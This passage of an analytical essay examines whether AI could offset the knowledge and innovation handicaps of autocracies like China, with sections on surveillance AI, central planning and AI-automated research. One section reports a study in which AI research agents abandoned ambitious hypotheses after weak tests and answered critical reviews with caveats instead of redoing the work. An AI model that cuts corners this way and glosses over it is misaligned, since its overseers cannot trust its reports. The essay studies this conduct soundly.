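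Bequelin also questions whether Chinese repression is as mild as Lind's term "low-intensity repression" implies. He notes that, according to the United Nations, China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang. This matters for Lind's theory as well as morally, because a state that can find opponents early can have both a free market and public order. Other autocrats who relax controls without China's police capacity may face unrest and still not achieve growth.

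### Provinces in competition

The economist Chenggang Xu has a more specific explanation for China's growth. Beijing decides who runs each province, but the provinces run most of the economy. *Institutional Genes* (Xu, 2025) calls this system "regionally administered totalitarianism" and develops the theory from his 2011 paper on how institutions shaped China's reforms. That paper won him the country's top economics prize, according to The Wire China's *Chenggang Xu on Why It's Right to Call China Totalitarian* (2025).

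In *The Totalitarian Gene* (Pei, 2026), a review of the book, the political scientist Minxin Pei describes how this worked. After 1979 the party promoted local officials largely for economic growth, so officials who wanted promotion had a reason to attract investors and protect private entrepreneurs, whom the law did little to protect. When a reform worked in one place, ambitious officials elsewhere copied it.

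Provinces are also easier to compare than the industrial ministries through which Moscow ran its economy. Suppose province A would normally grow by 10 per cent and province B by 7 per cent, but a fall in exports takes 5 points off both. The gap is still 3 points, so Beijing can tell that A is doing better without working out how much the fall in exports hurt. A coal ministry and a chemicals ministry face different problems, so each minister can plausibly blame a bad year on something that did not affect the other.

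If Xu is right, China's growth is evidence for the value of division inside a fused regime, and much weaker evidence for the value of fusion. Each province pursued growth independently with its own budget, and investors could move their capital away from officials who treated them badly. The central government set the goal and rewarded the winners, which mattered because provinces left entirely to themselves might have concentrated on taxing each other's goods. But voters in a federal democracy can also compare their government with a neighbouring one, so this kind of competition does not depend on one-party rule.

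The same system produced the worst famine in modern history. Xu traces it to the Great Leap Forward of 1958, when Mao Zedong moved economic powers from cautious central planners to the provinces but kept control of appointments. Provincial leaders competed to please him by setting up communes and inflating their harvest figures. They then seized grain from the peasants to match those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

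The main change between 1958 and 1979 was the goal. Regional competition gave the ruler many attempts at reaching his goal, but no province could tell him publicly that the goal was wrong. Competition could therefore greatly reduce the innovation penalty while leaving much of the adaptation penalty in place. The party gave up the Great Leap after about three years, but Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, and market reform came only after his death. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), Pei calls it a paradox that dictatorships do well when they have no genuine dictator.

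### Tighter control since 2013

Frey thinks China is now losing the advantage that Xu describes. Licences, credit and contracts increasingly go to politically reliable conglomerates, and the authorities enforce competition law selectively. Anti-corruption campaigns have made loyalty a condition of survival, so officials take fewer risks. In his account, the provincial experiments that were once vital have declined.

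He also mentions that officials now chase crude indicators such as patent counts, and have filled the registries with low-value filings. This suggests a problem with regional competition that goes deeper than Xi's policies. Beijing could rank provinces by growth because growth was roughly what it wanted. It has no comparable measure of invention, so it rewards proxies such as patent counts, and officials pursue those instead. The patent counts in Lind's evidence are therefore less impressive than they look.

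Frey's example of a firm that succeeded without strong political connections is DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose AI models attracted worldwide attention in early 2025. He argues that such firms are the most innovative but also the most exposed, since no court would protect them if the party's priorities changed, so they have to spend money and attention on making political friends. That burden is plausible, but DeepSeek is poor evidence of decline, because it was founded in 2023, ten years into the period in which Frey thinks control was tightening.

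Xu is more pessimistic than Frey. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Xu writes that the party has reasserted rigid control since 2013 and reversed much of the earlier liberalisation. *Institutional Genes* argues that the regional system that produced China's growth also makes that growth unsustainable in the long term. Pei's review explains three reasons why.

- The party can still take or restrict private property whenever it feels threatened by private wealth, as it did in its campaign against the "disorderly expansion of capital".
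- State firms hold the most important industries and much of finance, which limits competition.
- Local officials borrowed heavily against land to produce quick growth, and China's total debt is now close to 300 per cent of GDP.

Qian and Roland argued that competition for capital would discourage local governments from rescuing failing firms. It may have done so, but it did not stop officials from taking on debt for projects that would look good before their next promotion.

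Xu doubts that the party can escape the penalty through reform. He uses "institutional genes" to mean basic arrangements that reproduce themselves and shape later institutions. Imperial China had three that he considers decisive. The emperor appointed local officials, held ultimate control of the land, and selected his administrators by an examination that also taught them what to think. Xu argues that these arrangements left no independent group able to limit the ruler, and that Soviet communism took root easily in such a society. Private property and civil society began to grow in the 1980s, but the party kept the means to suppress them. In July 2015 the police arrested several hundred lawyers across the country in one day. According to Xu, only revolutions have replaced totalitarian regimes.

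Xu makes a good case that the party can withdraw whatever independence it has granted. His claim that growth cannot last is harder to judge, because he gives no date by which growth should falter. A property bubble is weak evidence of an innovation penalty, since Japan and the United States both had property bubbles under elected governments. Many of the industries on Lind's list did best after 2013, when the controls were tightening.

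That timing does not refute Frey and Xu either. An engineer who helped build a leading battery firm in 2020 may have trained in the 1990s and joined a private company in the 2000s, when officials were competing to protect such companies. If recentralisation harms invention, the damage should appear among firms that have yet to start, so it will take years to see. Bequelin reports that Lind herself accepts that Xi's habit of treating everything, including the economy, as a security matter is beginning to produce the usual problems of autocracies.

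### Surveillance and software

The party's fear of opposition may have encouraged invention in surveillance. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined this for facial recognition, combining 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition firms.

Beraja and colleagues first tested whether unrest led local police to buy the technology. They compared each prefecture, the level of government below a province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both, so they also used the weather. On a day with protests elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people protest locally,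 but it should not otherwise affect what the local police order months later. Unrest predicted from the weather had a larger effect, of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Police forces also bought more cameras after unrest. Forces that had bought AI went on to hire fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks.

The police bought the most AI where they expected trouble, which made it harder to tell whether the purchases reduced protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually makes protest more likely had less effect in prefectures that already had more police AI. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect better-run local governments.

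This is the weakest part of the study. The main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, though some versions of the analysis give stronger significance. The data on unrest come from news reports, so if better surveillance also helped officials keep protests out of the news, some of the apparent calm would reflect unreported protests. Beraja and colleagues think this is unlikely, because Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and the patterns are similar for milder events and more sensitive ones.

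Finally, Beraja and colleagues followed suppliers whose first government contract came from the police in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Within two years, such a firm had produced about 10 more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 49 per cent. About five of the additional products were for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before the contract.

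Any government contract might help a young firm, so Beraja and colleagues also compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in places with as much unrest. The police contracts led to 4 to 10 more products, depending on the method, though one of the six estimates was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Firms with police contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting AI. Firms without contracts did not seem to lose out.

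Data probably explain part of the effect. One police contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could cover at least 30 million people. A company that learns to recognise faces on that scale can use some of the same data and methods in software for shops. According to a University of Bremen summary, a related paper treats such data as a state subsidy. The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage* makes a similar argument about the United Arab Emirates, which let its firms train models on anonymised hospital records. It contrasts China and the Emirates with the European Union, whose AI Act bans most facial recognition in public spaces.

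A democracy can also be a demanding customer and share public data, though its courts and voters will object to some uses. The Strategist therefore goes too far in concluding that a democracy could not copy this approach. Beraja and colleagues themselves compare China's police contracts with American defence research, which helped to create the internet.

Facial recognition also helps a ruler to stay in power, so he has reason to welcome it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a fearful ruler blocks inventions that might remove him. The study therefore shows that the innovation penalty can disappear, or even reverse, where an invention strengthens the ruler. It gives little reason to expect the same for techniques that help people to organise or publish. Beraja and colleagues add that most of the new products were small inventions, and that they could not tell whether the boom drew engineers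 and money away from other fields. Their data also end before the spread of chatbots, which learn largely from text, so police video is of little use for training them. Because chatbots will discuss any subject, they give a censor much more to worry about than facial recognition does.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Two measurements from 2026 suggest that China is close behind the United States in AI. In May the research institute Epoch AI put open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, about four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open, so this measures the gap between the countries only indirectly. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, directly compared two Chinese open-weight models with the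 leading models and put them four to seven months behind. That comparison covered only cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

These gaps look much smaller than the Soviet lag of three to ten years in computing, but comparing them in years somewhat overstates China's advantage. New generations of chips then arrived about every three years, so a Soviet memory chip that was three to five years behind was one or two generations behind. Leading AI firms now release a stronger model every few months, so a model that is six months behind may also be a generation behind. China's position is still much better than the Soviet one, because its firms can offer their models to millions of users, while the Soviet Union could not make enough chips for its own factories.

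A gap in months does not measure the innovation penalty, because other factors also affect it. American export controls have kept many of the best AI chips out of China, which would slow its firms under any government. But a follower can catch up faster by reading published research, avoiding its rivals' failed experiments and training a model on a foreign model's answers. Hendrix mentions a US House committee report that treated DeepSeek's success largely as theft. Lind gives Chinese firms more credit, writing that their significant innovations in design and training made their models much cheaper to run.

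Suppose a Chinese model is six months behind. If chip controls delayed its makers by five months and learning from American models saved them eight, they would have been nine months behind without either. If the controls delayed them by eight months and learning saved only one, they would have been a month ahead. Nobody knows the real figures, so the six-month gap is compatible with a serious penalty or with none. Even a gap corrected for both effects would partly reflect how much money and how many engineers each country had.

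The trend could be more informative than the gap at any one date, but the same doubts apply. A follower that depends on the leader's discoveries can stay four months behind for years, as Soviet instrument makers stayed about ten years behind. Better evidence would be a series of important techniques that Chinese laboratories developed first and American ones adopted. DeepSeek's efficient designs are a start, and they came from a firm that Frey describes as a political outsider.

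## Could AI give a central ruler the knowledge he lacks?

A fused regime could use AI both to make better products and to govern. A ruler who controls every ministry and bank still has to find out what is happening in his country, and some economists have argued since the 1940s that he never can. If AI gave him that knowledge, he might use money and labour better than past planners did and notice his mistakes sooner.

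### Hayek's knowledge problem

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could have that information. A government might gather scientific knowledge by appointing good experts, but an economy also depends on what Hayek called "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipping agent knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which of his machines could do more work. Such facts may be useless by next week, and some of this knowledge is hard to put into words. Official statistics leave out most of this knowledge, because a clerk has to ignore the differences between two machines to count them together.

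Hayek concluded that the people with local knowledge should make the decisions. They also need some information about the rest of the economy, and he thought prices gave them enough. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less tin without needing to know why.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI may turn the main handicap of twentieth-century autocracies into a decisive advantage. He wrote that these regimes tried to gather all information and power in one place, when nobody could process so much information centrally. Machine learning can process it, and usually works better with more data. In Harari's example, a government orders all its citizens to hand over their DNA and medical records, and so pulls ahead of societies with stricter privacy in medical research.

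### When headquarters should own the café

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) turn Hayek's argument into a model of a firm and work out what transformative AI would change. In a simple case, the firm has a headquarters and two café managers. Before they divide the earnings, each decides how much effort to make, and no contract can specify that effort. A manager might spend her evenings learning what people in her neighbourhood like to eat, but only if she expects to keep some of the extra income. Ownership matters because it determines what she could earn without headquarters.

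The three divide the earnings by the Shapley value, which gives each the average of what he or she adds on arrival, taken over every possible order of arrival. In half of the orders, a manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what she can earn alone, because the managers cannot do business with each other directly. In a sixth of them she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager, and in a third she arrives last.

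Who should own the cafés then depends on two numbers. The first, *α*, is the share of the value of a manager's extra effort that she could still realise alone. The second, *λ*, is the factor by which headquarters multiplies the value of effort when it runs both cafés together, for instance by sending one café's surplus pastries to the other.

Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort adds £60 when she works with headquarters and they run only her café. If *α* is 0.2, the same hour adds £12 when she works alone. The table shows how much of this she can expect to receive. It leaves out the cases in which all three are present, because they add the same amount under every arrangement.

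| Who owns the cafés | From working alone (half of the orders) | From working with headquarters only (a sixth of the orders) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each manager owns her own | £6 | £10 | £16 |
| Headquarters owns both, but only the managers have the local knowledge | £0 | £10 | £10 |
| Headquarters owns both and has the knowledge, *λ* = 1.5 | £0 | £15 | £15 |
| Headquarters owns both and has the knowledge, *λ* = 2 | £0 | £20 | £20 |

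Hayek's argument corresponds to the comparison between £16 and £10. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager is present, it can run only one of them, because nobody else knows the other café's customers. Central ownership therefore takes away what the manager could earn alone, gives her nothing in return, and doesn't make headquarters try any harder. As long as managers cannot hand over their knowledge, local ownership does better.

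AI could let headquarters learn what the managers know from sales records, recordings and transcripts. With one manager present, headquarters could then run both cafés, and the manager's expected reward would be £10 times *λ*. That exceeds £16 if *λ* is above 1.6. In general, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership does better if

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the formula leaves out a benefit of central ownership, which always gives headquarters a stronger reason to work hard itself. In this example, the firm is certain to earn more under central ownership when *λ* is above 1.6, but it might also earn more below that. At a *λ* of 1.5, the managers would try slightly less hard, but headquarters would try harder, which might more than make up for it.

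Headquarters must also be able to cope with everything it learns. If a firm has *N* cafés and headquarters can keep track of only *K* of them, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

With 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.2, *λ* has to be above 12 if headquarters can follow only ten cafés, but only above 1.2 if it can follow them all. AI would therefore favour the centre even if it only increased *K*. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that *λ* is the same whichever cafés headquarters combines and however many it combines, an assumption they call quite strong.

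The model also assumes that AI can transfer tacit knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) explains why this is possible. AI learns from examples, so it can store something like tacit knowledge in its parameters. A firm can then copy the AI as many times as it wants, though nobody can extract the knowledge as a set of rules. This applies to mental work. The paper puts manual skills in a separate category, which AI-controlled robots may be able to automate in the future. Even with AI, a ruler who wanted the Huguenot weavers' skills might still have needed the weavers.

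Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from American shops. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to decide when each shop mixed dough, what it baked and when it handed out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. The market share of the four largest retail firms rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. These cases show that information technology can move decisions to the centre of a firm. They are weaker evidence about AI, because most of the change came before modern AI and large chains also grew for other reasons, such as bargaining power over suppliers.

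Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to remain local, because a model trained on past data can fail in rare situations and people on the spot may react better during turbulence or innovation. The exception for turbulence and innovation could cover many decisions in a country at the technological frontier, where firms face unfamiliar problems more often than a chain of biscuit shops does.

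### When the headquarters is a government

AI could also move knowledge from the center outward. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a franchise's headquarters often has more tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains than its local managers, who largely follow a manual. If AI gave the owner of one restaurant the same skill in forecasting demand and managing stock, she might not need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen but still expect central control to win where coordination matters a great deal.

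Goldfarb's argument depends on many people having access to powerful AI. He expects this if several developers compete and regulators allow open models. A fused regime could prevent such wide access by licensing models and deciding who may use them, although open-weight models would make these rules harder to enforce. AI might therefore spread out decision-making in a country where power is already divided, and concentrate it where a ruler controls access to AI.

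Goldfarb also doubts that this model supports conclusions about Hayek, command economies and socialism. If it does, he says, the same reasoning could just as well predict a new era of "entrepreneurial democratic capitalism". His doubt is reasonable, because the model's managers and headquarters choose an ownership arrangement together and so pick the one that produces most, while a ruler may pick the one that keeps him in power. A café manager can resign, and customers can leave a badly run chain, but a fused regime can forbid resignations and rival chains. Walmart can also see whether its central decisions make money, because it buys and sells at prices it does not fully control. A government that owned everything would set those prices itself, so it would lack this test.

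The model may nevertheless point to a political danger. In *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018) consider a wholesaler who needs a retailer's knowledge of local customers. The wholesaler and retailer share the revenue equally, so each works less hard than would be best for both. If sensors and AI give the wholesaler the same knowledge, he can hire the retailer for just enough to compensate her for her effort, and both work harder. Their combined gain, net of effort, rises by a third, from 3/16 to 1/4 in the model's units, but the retailer's own gain falls from 3/32 to zero.

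Rulers have often tolerated merchants and other independent groups partly because they needed what those groups knew. If AI supplied that knowledge, a ruler would have less reason to bargain with them. He could then fuse economic and political power while losing less output than Soviet leaders did. Brynjolfsson and Benzell also warn that centralised information could lead to corruption or even totalitarianism.

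### A plan with 12 billion variables

Even a planner who knew everything would have to calculate what to do. The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) how long it would take a computer to find the best plan for the Soviet economy. He began with the relatively easy case of linear programming, a way to find the best combination of outputs when each unit takes the same inputs to make as the last. The number of steps grows roughly as *n*<sup>3.5</sup>, where *n* is the number of quantities the planner must choose.

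The Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. A good program in 2012 could handle that many quantities in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate figure for each place. With 1,000 places there are 12 billion quantities, and the calculation takes 1,000<sup>3.5</sup>, or about 30 billion, times as long, which is roughly a thousand years for one plan.

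Faster computers and better methods could reduce this time enormously. Martin Grötschel, an expert on such calculations, observed that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Shalizi's formula also gives the time needed to guarantee a nearly optimal plan. A ruler could settle for a much less efficient one, since real markets aren't perfectly efficient either.

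Shalizi anticipates part of this reply. Under his formula, accepting a slightly worse plan saves very little time. To save much more, the planner would have to ignore some of the connections between products and plan each part of the economy separately, and the parts would then behave much like independent firms. Many industries are also harder to plan than linear programming assumes, because they have large fixed costs. An aircraft from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel however few passengers it carries, and no general method finds the best plan quickly in such cases. AI might still find good plans by trial and learning, without any guarantee that they were the best. Shalizi's calculation is a strong argument against a perfect plan for a whole economy, but much weaker against a useful plan for part of it. He accepts that planning is possible within limited areas, and that those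 areas will grow with computing power.

His other objection is that someone has to choose the plan's goal, and more computing power would not remove that problem. A firm can aim for profit, but a planner has to decide how many towels are worth one more nappy, and make similar choices for millions of other goods. Citizens disagree about these choices, and they could not debate every detail of a plan that large. A dictator would not solve the problem, because he has no real opinion about most of the choices and has to leave them to officials, who will settle them by bargaining and favouritism.

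AI could help by using what people buy to estimate what they want, as online shops already do, but it could not settle whose wishes should count for more. People also often find they dislike what they asked for, so even a good plan needs constant correction. In a market, unsold goods provide some of that correction. Shalizi adds that markets give more weight to the wishes of the rich than to the needs of the poor.

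### Officials who lie and citizens who keep quiet

Shalizi also notes that people will lie to planners about what they have and what they can make, and that there is no good mathematical way to deal with this. Soviet targets gave managers a reason to hide spare capacity, and Chinese provincial leaders inflated their harvests during the Great Leap Forward.

Fear can make such lies more common over time. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper, models how a rational dictator can lose touch with reality. Repression makes him safer for the moment but gives him more to fear if he loses power. So he chooses subordinates more for loyalty than for competence, which makes a serious mistake more likely. Repression and bad decisions then reinforce each other.

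In principle, AI could relieve this problem. A dictator distrusts competent ministers because they might replace him, but a capable computer program has no army or faction with which to do so. He would still depend, however, on whoever ran the program and supplied its data.

In *Spirals of Delusion*, the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) therefore expect AI to make autocrats' errors worse. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) presents the argument as a reply to Harari. If officials' careers depend on a figure, they will manipulate it, and a model trained on false figures will make false predictions. AI can also reinforce an error. If the police make more arrests in one district because they patrol it more, a model trained on the arrest records may rate the district as disloyal. The police then patrol it even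 more and make more arrests, which seem to confirm the rating. Similar mistakes happen in democracies, but there residents can protest, journalists can investigate and courts can intervene.

Farrell describes the 2022 article as a set of plausible claims rather than a tested theory. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, political scientist Eddie Yang's study of censorship on the Chinese social network Weibo, provides better evidence. Censorship software learns from what people write, but people who fear punishment stop writing what they think, so the more successfully a government represses its critics, the less its software can learn about them. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem".

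Yang tested this on 10 million Weibo posts, using a model that a Chinese social media company had built to rate how politically sensitive a post was. The model was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. According to the summary of his results in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), its accuracy fell further during crises, when people showed what they really thought. Farrell reports that adding more censored posts improved the model very little, while adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which Chinese censors did not control, improved it significantly. On this evidence, an autocracy's AI depends partly on data from freer societies.

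Depending on foreign data may not be much of a handicap if those data are easy to get. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from countries with little censorship, before anyone adapts them for a censor. However, Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that foreign posts only partly replace the missing domestic ones, and that Chinese users keep inventing new puns and euphemisms to avoid detection. Newer models may be better at understanding puns, though. Yang's result is therefore good evidence that repression damages the data, but weaker evidence of how much it would damage the performance of a model built in 2026.

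Yang also measured how well software recognises sensitive posts, which differs from knowing what people want or whether a policy works. A government could become very good at deleting complaints without understanding them. Beraja and colleagues' study of facial recognition suggests a similar risk. If police AI prevents protests, as they found, a ruler loses one way to learn that a local policy has failed.

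Better data would not eliminate mistakes about individuals either. As *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) explains, any system that predicts who is a threat needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a city of a million people contains 1,000 organisers of a secret opposition. With a low threshold, the system identifies 900 of them but also accuses 9,990 innocent people, or 1 per cent of everyone else. With a high threshold, it accuses only 999 innocent people but identifies only 600 organisers. Mass arrests of innocent people can create new opponents, while missing real ones leaves the ruler exposed. According to the article, these opposing risks are why China has swung between tightening control and suddenly loosening it.

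A more accurate model could reduce both kinds of error at once, so the dilemma may become less severe as AI improves. Police in a democracy face the same dilemma, but they have a better chance of discovering their errors because someone they wrongly accuse can usually complain in public and go to court.

### Instruments that bypass officials

Farrell and colleagues' argument is strongest when the data come from people who have something to hide. But a satellite can estimate a rice crop without a report from the local party secretary, meters can record a factory's electricity use, and railways can weigh the grain they carry. With such measurements in 1958, Beijing could have checked the provinces' harvest reports and found that the reported grain did not exist.

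AI makes comparisons like this much easier. A model could check a province's claimed growth against its freight, tax receipts, power use and night-time lights. An official exaggerating growth would have to falsify all of these consistently, which is harder than changing one number. This is the best reason to expect AI to reduce the adaptation penalty, and the problem of false reports that Farrell describes only partly applies to such checks.

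But officials can tamper with instruments as well as reports. In 2016 environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality monitors to lower the readings. A court jailed them the following year, so a central government can catch such tampering. This is harder if the culprits work for the agency that collects and analyses all the data, because the ruler has no independent figures to compare with theirs. He could set up a second agency, but he would have to protect its staff when they contradicted the first.

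Instruments also measure some things much better than others. A satellite can show that a field is empty, but not whether farmers would grow more if they could sell the crop themselves. Someone has to let some farmers try it to find out. Opinions are harder to measure than crops because people change what they say when they know the state is listening. Farrell notes that autocracies already run opinion polls whose results only officials may read. Private conversations with chatbots might reveal more than such polls or public posts, because people ask chatbots about things they would not discuss in public. But once users suspect the police can read those conversations, Yang's problem is likely to return.

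*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is more hopeful about AI advisers. It proposes training AI to make accurate forecasts even when they contradict popular opinion, and giving those forecasts to leaders at all levels. It calls the suppression of unpopular truths the "Galileo problem". Such forecasts could especially help a dictator whose ministers fear him. The paper does not test whether a government that punishes unwelcome opinions would build such a system or let it run without interference.

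Chinese regulation suggests that AI might not give a central ruler the knowledge he lacks. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* explains that China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to follow "core socialist values". Developers have to keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter the model's answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) also links authoritarian control of information to what language models refuse to discuss. An official who used one of these models to assess a controversial policy might get much the same answer as he would from a colleague who was afraid to criticize it.

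The ruler could keep an uncensored model for himself, just as he keeps secret opinion polls. This is probably the best answer to Farrell and colleagues, because he could censor the public without censoring the advice he receives. The model's information about his country would still be limited to what his officials and subjects were willing to record. Other people who could correct a mistake, such as engineers, local officials and journalists, would still use the censored version. If he gave them all the uncensored one, he would also give them arguments against his rule. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* mentions a more optimistic view, that chatbots undermine dictatorships because they are hard to censor. A ruler who shared that view would have good reason to restrict them, even if this made his government less competent.

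Free countries can use the same satellites, meters and models, and can publish the results for critics to check. AI would therefore remove the fused regimes' handicap only if it helped them more than their rivals. It might help them more with simple physical facts, because false reports are already a bigger problem in fused regimes. It is less likely to do so with facts that depend on people speaking honestly.

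### Bad news that a ruler rejects

Accurate information also has to change the ruler's mind. In July 1959, when the Great Leap Forward was already causing hunger, China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised it in a private letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and began purging officials who held similar views. The Great Leap intensified, and the famine continued for about two more years.

Mao had too little reliable information, partly because he had made it dangerous to give him any. An AI system would not have feared him as Peng's colleagues did, and it could have shown him the real state of the harvest. But he could have switched it off or ordered its developers to change the forecast. AI could greatly help a ruler who wants to correct his mistakes, especially if his officials have been hiding them, but it would do little for one who refuses to admit them.

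## Could AI supply invention without independent inventors?

Rulers who punish people for speaking frankly lose inventions as well as warnings, because potential inventors keep quiet, leave or never start. AI might prevent the loss of inventions. If software did the research, a ruler would own it outright and could run as many copies as he had computers for. The software would not need free speech or secure property, and it could not flee abroad as the Huguenots did. If the party drove out an engineer like Staros, a copy could continue work on his designs the same day.

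This would undo much of the bargain that Lind describes in China, where the party tolerated some independence because it wanted the results. A thief can still copy a model's parameters onto a disk, and the regime would then lose its monopoly. But it would keep the original and could go on using it for research, whereas France lost both the monopoly and the worker when a Huguenot weaver left.

China's government is already building AI systems for research. Mint's *With an eye on America, China is beefing up its AI-controlled labs* describes ScienceOne, a research platform that the Chinese Academy of Sciences offers to hundreds of universities and laboratories. In Shenzhen, the drug-discovery firm XtalPi runs a laboratory where an AI model proposes a hypothesis, directs robots to test it and uses the results to plan the next experiment. According to Mint, such laboratories are likely to help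 Chinese manufacturing a good deal but unlikely, for now, to produce big scientific breakthroughs.

### Who has measured AI research, and what they found

Most figures on AI doing research come from companies that sell AI, and they mainly concern research on AI itself. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, warns that outsiders' knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from these companies.

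Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, now writes most of the company's code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September, presents an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

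| Who measured | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its new code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | More than 80 per cent |
| Anthropic | How much Claude could speed up a program that trains a small model, April 2026 | About 52 times (a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times) |
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1 per cent in February 2026, 26 per cent in August |
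| OpenAI | Working time of AI agents for each day of human work, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 eight-hour days |
| OpenAI | Share of successful tasks, of a kind that takes people four to eight hours, in which a person had to intervene | More than half |

These figures measure activity better than they measure discovery. Anthropic says its engineers' eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It built its index from internal work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. OpenAI's count of agent hours does not show how much the agents achieved. Both companies say that people still choose the research priorities, and at OpenAI high-level planning makes up only a tiny share of what agents write.

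METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is for outsiders to check how much AI R&D has accelerated at a company. METR, which evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

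A test by researchers outside the AI companies gave a much less favorable result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent, a program that works through long tasks by itself, running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results as they would a conference submission and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

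The agents handled all the engineering, which most of the team had not expected. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas. But they gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that their papers were not good enough, but they added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its budget too fast but otherwise failed in much the same ways.

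The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and better models have appeared since. Their study is good evidence about the agents of mid-2026, but it doesn't show how long the weakness will last.

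Anthropic's best research result probably doesn't contradict Kirgis and colleagues' findings, though it appears to. The company asked whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. It scored each method by how much it closed the performance gap between a model trained with poor supervision and one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing, although their method did not work as well on full-size models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, so the agents could always tell whether a change had helped, whereas the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test had no such score.

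Soviet engineers also did best where officials could check the result, such as whether a rocket had reached orbit. On the 2026 evidence, AI has the same strengths and weaknesses in research that fused regimes already had.

Outside computing, research also needs physical experiments. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which reviews the science of 2025, describes the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as still short.

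### What is left of Frey's objection?

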